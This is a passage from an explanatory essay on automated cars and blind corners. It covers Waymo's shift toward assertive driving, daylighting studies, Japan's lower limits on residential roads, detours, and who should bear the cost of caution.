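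Waymo has already changed how cautious its cars are. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (*The Wall Street Journal*, "Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies", 2025). He says this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

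According to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025), passengers noticed that Waymo's cars hesitated less, passed obstacles more closely and overtook sooner. Observers also described cars accelerating hard at pedestrian crossings or rolling through stop signs. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the Journal's reporter, also reports abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

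These changes have different effects at a blind corner. A car that takes its turn more assertively at a junction with clear views saves time without passing any hidden space faster. But if a car passes a parked van half a metre closer, a brisk walker who steps out reaches the car's path 0.3 seconds sooner. A rolling stop at 10 km/h saves about 2.3 seconds compared with a full stop, but it also gives the sensors less time to observe the side street. The reports describe individual manoeuvres and give no crash rates or travel times, so they are not enough to judge whether the new style is more dangerous overall.

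Because a fleet's cars share software, one cautious rule can also stop hundreds of them on the same evening. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco that knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks. Waymo's cars call for remote guidance when a traffic light is not working, and during the outage many of them stopped and blocked traffic.

### Why the delay may matter less than it seems

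The 120-second trip assumes a steady 30 km/h, which is rare in town. If traffic lights and queues add another two minutes, the 33 seconds lost at corners add about a seventh to the travel time instead of more than a quarter. Caution also adds no delay where the car would have had to stop anyway, for instance to give way.

A car that arrives later sometimes waits less at the next red light, as people often argue, but on other trips it just misses a green and waits for the whole red. If the car arrives at a random point in the signal's cycle, these effects cancel out and the average delay stays at 33 seconds.

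The stronger argument is that slower traffic injures fewer people. *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions* reports that the first 30 km/h zones in Barcelona reduced injuries by 12.2%, and by 18.5% at street crossings. In 2020, the city extended the limit to nearly all its streets, except the beltway and arterial roads. If automated cars slow the traffic behind them, some of that delay may bring a similar benefit, although a car that slows only at corners will have less effect than a limit on the whole street.

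### Clearing parked cars from corners

Graubohm and colleagues suggest changing streets so that people cannot step out of hidden spaces right beside traffic. The simplest way is to ban parking near crossings, which American planners call daylighting.

Suppose a row of vans ends right at a crossing. An automated car passes them with 1 metre of clearance, and its roof sensor is 2 metres from the side of the vans and 2 metres behind the bumper. A pedestrian leaves the kerb at 1.6 m/s, half a metre beyond the last van. With a response time of 1 second and braking of 6.5 m/s², the car can stop in time only if it is travelling below 1 km/h. If the row instead ends 6.1 metres (20 feet) before the crossing, the car can stop in time from about 27 km/h. Clearing one or two parking spaces would remove almost all of the delay.

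The clearance protects only people who use the crossing. Someone who steps out directly in front of the last van is as hard to see as before, and the girl in Santa Monica crossed between queuing cars. The clearance also fails if someone parks in it illegally.

Evidence from human traffic is more mixed. *Daylighting and Street Safety* (2025), a study by New York City's transport department, compared injuries before and after changes at 756 junctions, using nearby junctions to allow for wider trends. Where the city had put objects such as posts or planters in the cleared space, a pedestrian was injured every 3.4 years on average, compared with an estimated 2.3 years without the change, or about a third fewer injuries. Widening the pavement into the parking lane worked better, with one injury every 4.7 years instead of every 1.4. Signs alone had no statistically significant effect.

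The department also looked at 7,558 junctions where a fire hydrant or bus stop already kept the corner clear. Their injury rates, relative to nearby junctions, were 30% higher than at junctions without such a space. The department suggested that drivers who can see more may feel safer and pay less attention, and that an empty corner gives them room to turn faster.

Streetsblog NYC's *Bad Data Alert* (2025) reports that the City Council's data team disputed the comparison. The news site shares a parent company with a group that campaigns for daylighting. Bus stops attract pedestrians, so more injuries there may only reflect more people on foot. The team reanalysed more than 2,500 of the junctions and found that injuries were significantly linked with bus stops but not with hydrants. The original study also could not establish which corner a crash had happened at or whether an illegally parked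 car was blocking the view. Both sides agree that the data show no significant effect from signs alone.

Results from elsewhere also vary widely. NYC DOT cites a 14% fall in collisions after San Francisco cleared 80 junctions in one district. Streetsblog NYC mentions a 12% fall in collisions with pedestrians in Seattle and an 84% fall in crashes in a Dutch study. The range is so wide that the streets, the methods or the other changes made at the same time probably differed a great deal.

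In New York, the department announced a larger study of sign-only daylighting in a plan released on 1 December, according to *Let There Be Light* (Duggan, 2026). State law bans parking within 20 feet of a crossing, but New York City is exempt. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had promised to clear corners across the city, but his September road-safety plan fell short of that, according to *'Whole Lot of Nothing'* (Duggan, 2026).

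The finding on signs may not carry over to automated cars. They also drive faster when they can see more, but a car that follows the stopping rule speeds up only as much as its view allows. Clearing a corner would mainly save such a car time, whereas the hope with human drivers is to prevent injuries.

### Lower limits on narrow streets

On 1 September 2026, Japan cut the default speed limit from 60 to 30 km/h on ordinary roads without a centre line, marked lanes or a median. The National Police Agency says posted limits still take precedence and drivers should go slower than the limit when visibility requires it.

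Japan is lowering the speed limit on residential roads to 30 km/h, partly because around 300 children and older people die on them each year. That number has not fallen, even though accidents overall have. Residential roads make up about 70% of ordinary roads, and the change should mainly affect those less than 5.5 metres wide (Jiji Press, *Japan to lower residential road speed limit to 30 kph Tues*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). When the police proposed the change, they argued that a pedestrian's risk of death rises significantly above 30 km/h (The Japan Times, 2024).

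The crash rates support a focus on small roads. PATREC's *Redesigning residential roads* (2026) gives 87.1 accidents per 100 million vehicle-kilometres on small roads in Saitama prefecture, compared with 38.5 on arterial roads. In Kanagawa, the figures are 87.9 and 60.6. The comparison does not separate the effect of speed from that of junctions, parked vehicles or pedestrians. Three months is also too short to judge the new limit. The police plan to analyse traffic and accident numbers and to use portable speed cameras on narrow roads.

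A lower speed limit reduces the difference in speed between an automated car and the traffic around it. Slowing to 10 km/h for 15 metres delays a car travelling at 60 km/h by 10.3 seconds, and one travelling at 30 km/h by 5.5 seconds. The total journey does not get shorter, because everyone drives the rest of the street more slowly, but drivers behind an automated car have less reason to overtake.

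### Closing streets, one-way traffic and detours

Some towns close the road outside a school to most motor traffic at the start and end of the day, which in Britain is called a School Street. This keeps most vehicles away when children are most likely to run into the road. *The effect of a School Street intervention on children's active travel* followed pupils aged 8 to 11 at three Bradford schools with closures and four without. After a year, children at the schools with closures made about one fewer trip a week by active means, such as walking or cycling, relative to the comparison schools. The study did not measure injuries, and with so few schools the fall could have local causes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a closure will get more children walking. Parents who still drive have to stop somewhere, possibly beside parked cars on the next street.

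One-way traffic lets a car safely go faster on a one-lane bend, because it no longer has to leave room for an oncoming car to stop. The car can also keep further from parked vehicles, which oncoming traffic prevented in the hardest case that Graubohm and colleagues simulated. With a free lane 3 metres wide beside it, the car could keep more than 3 metres from the parked vehicles and pass at 30 km/h without slowing for a brisk walker. The drawbacks are longer routes for residents and the risk that human drivers will use the extra room to go faster.

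An operator can also route its cars round the worst corners without changing the street. The time lost at six corners is enough to drive 270 metres at 30 km/h, so a detour that avoids them and adds less than that would be quicker as well as safer. A routing program could count the expected delay at each corner as extra street length. Waymo has already avoided difficult roads by suspending motorway driving because of problems with construction zones, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

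Detours do not help when the passenger lives on the street with the blind corners. Dropping someone 100 metres away saves the car half a minute but adds more than a minute of walking, or much more for a person who walks with difficulty. If many cars take the same detour, the people who live along it get the traffic instead.

### Who should bear the cost?

Park and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the travel time lost for each collision avoided. In their pedestrian scene, every run had a hidden pedestrian, and the speed limit delayed the car by 1.2 seconds and prevented a collision in 14 of every 100 runs. If someone steps out once in 10,000 passes, the limit prevents about one collision in 71,000 passes, with a total delay of about 24 hours. The total delay per collision avoided is about 71 minutes near a school where someone steps out once in 500 passes, and about 2,400 hours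 on a road where it happens once in a million passes.

Few people would object to a total delay of 71 minutes, spread over thousands of trips, to keep a child from being hit. When the delay is 2,400 hours, some would rather spend the time or money on a more dangerous street. The calculation treats every collision alike, and it compares the sum of many people's small losses with one person's severe loss. People who reject that kind of trade would slow down at both places.

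Drivers and passengers have some choice about the risk, but the person who is struck usually has none, which is a reason for the vehicle's users to accept the delay. This is close to the position of the European safety groups who want automated cars to avoid anyone moving at a realistic speed. Waymo, in arguing for assertive driving, points to the drivers stuck behind a hesitant car, who did not choose to ride in it. But those drivers also endanger people at the same corners, so driving carefully themselves would have delayed them somewhat anyway.

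Changing the street shifts the burden to residents and taxpayers. New York's transport department forecast that clearing every corner would remove 300,000 of the city's roughly 3 million street parking spaces and cost $3 billion, or $10,000 per space removed. Opponents cited these figures, while supporters saw the existing exemption as favouring car owners over pedestrians. Unlike a cautious automated car, a cleared corner also improves the view for human drivers.

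Robotaxi companies might also have a reason to contribute. If their cars pass a corner 1,000 times a day and lose 5.5 seconds each time, clearing it would save them up to an hour and a half of driving a day. A city could charge them for part of the work, but it would then have to make sure that corners where children cross were cleared before those that delayed the most taxis.
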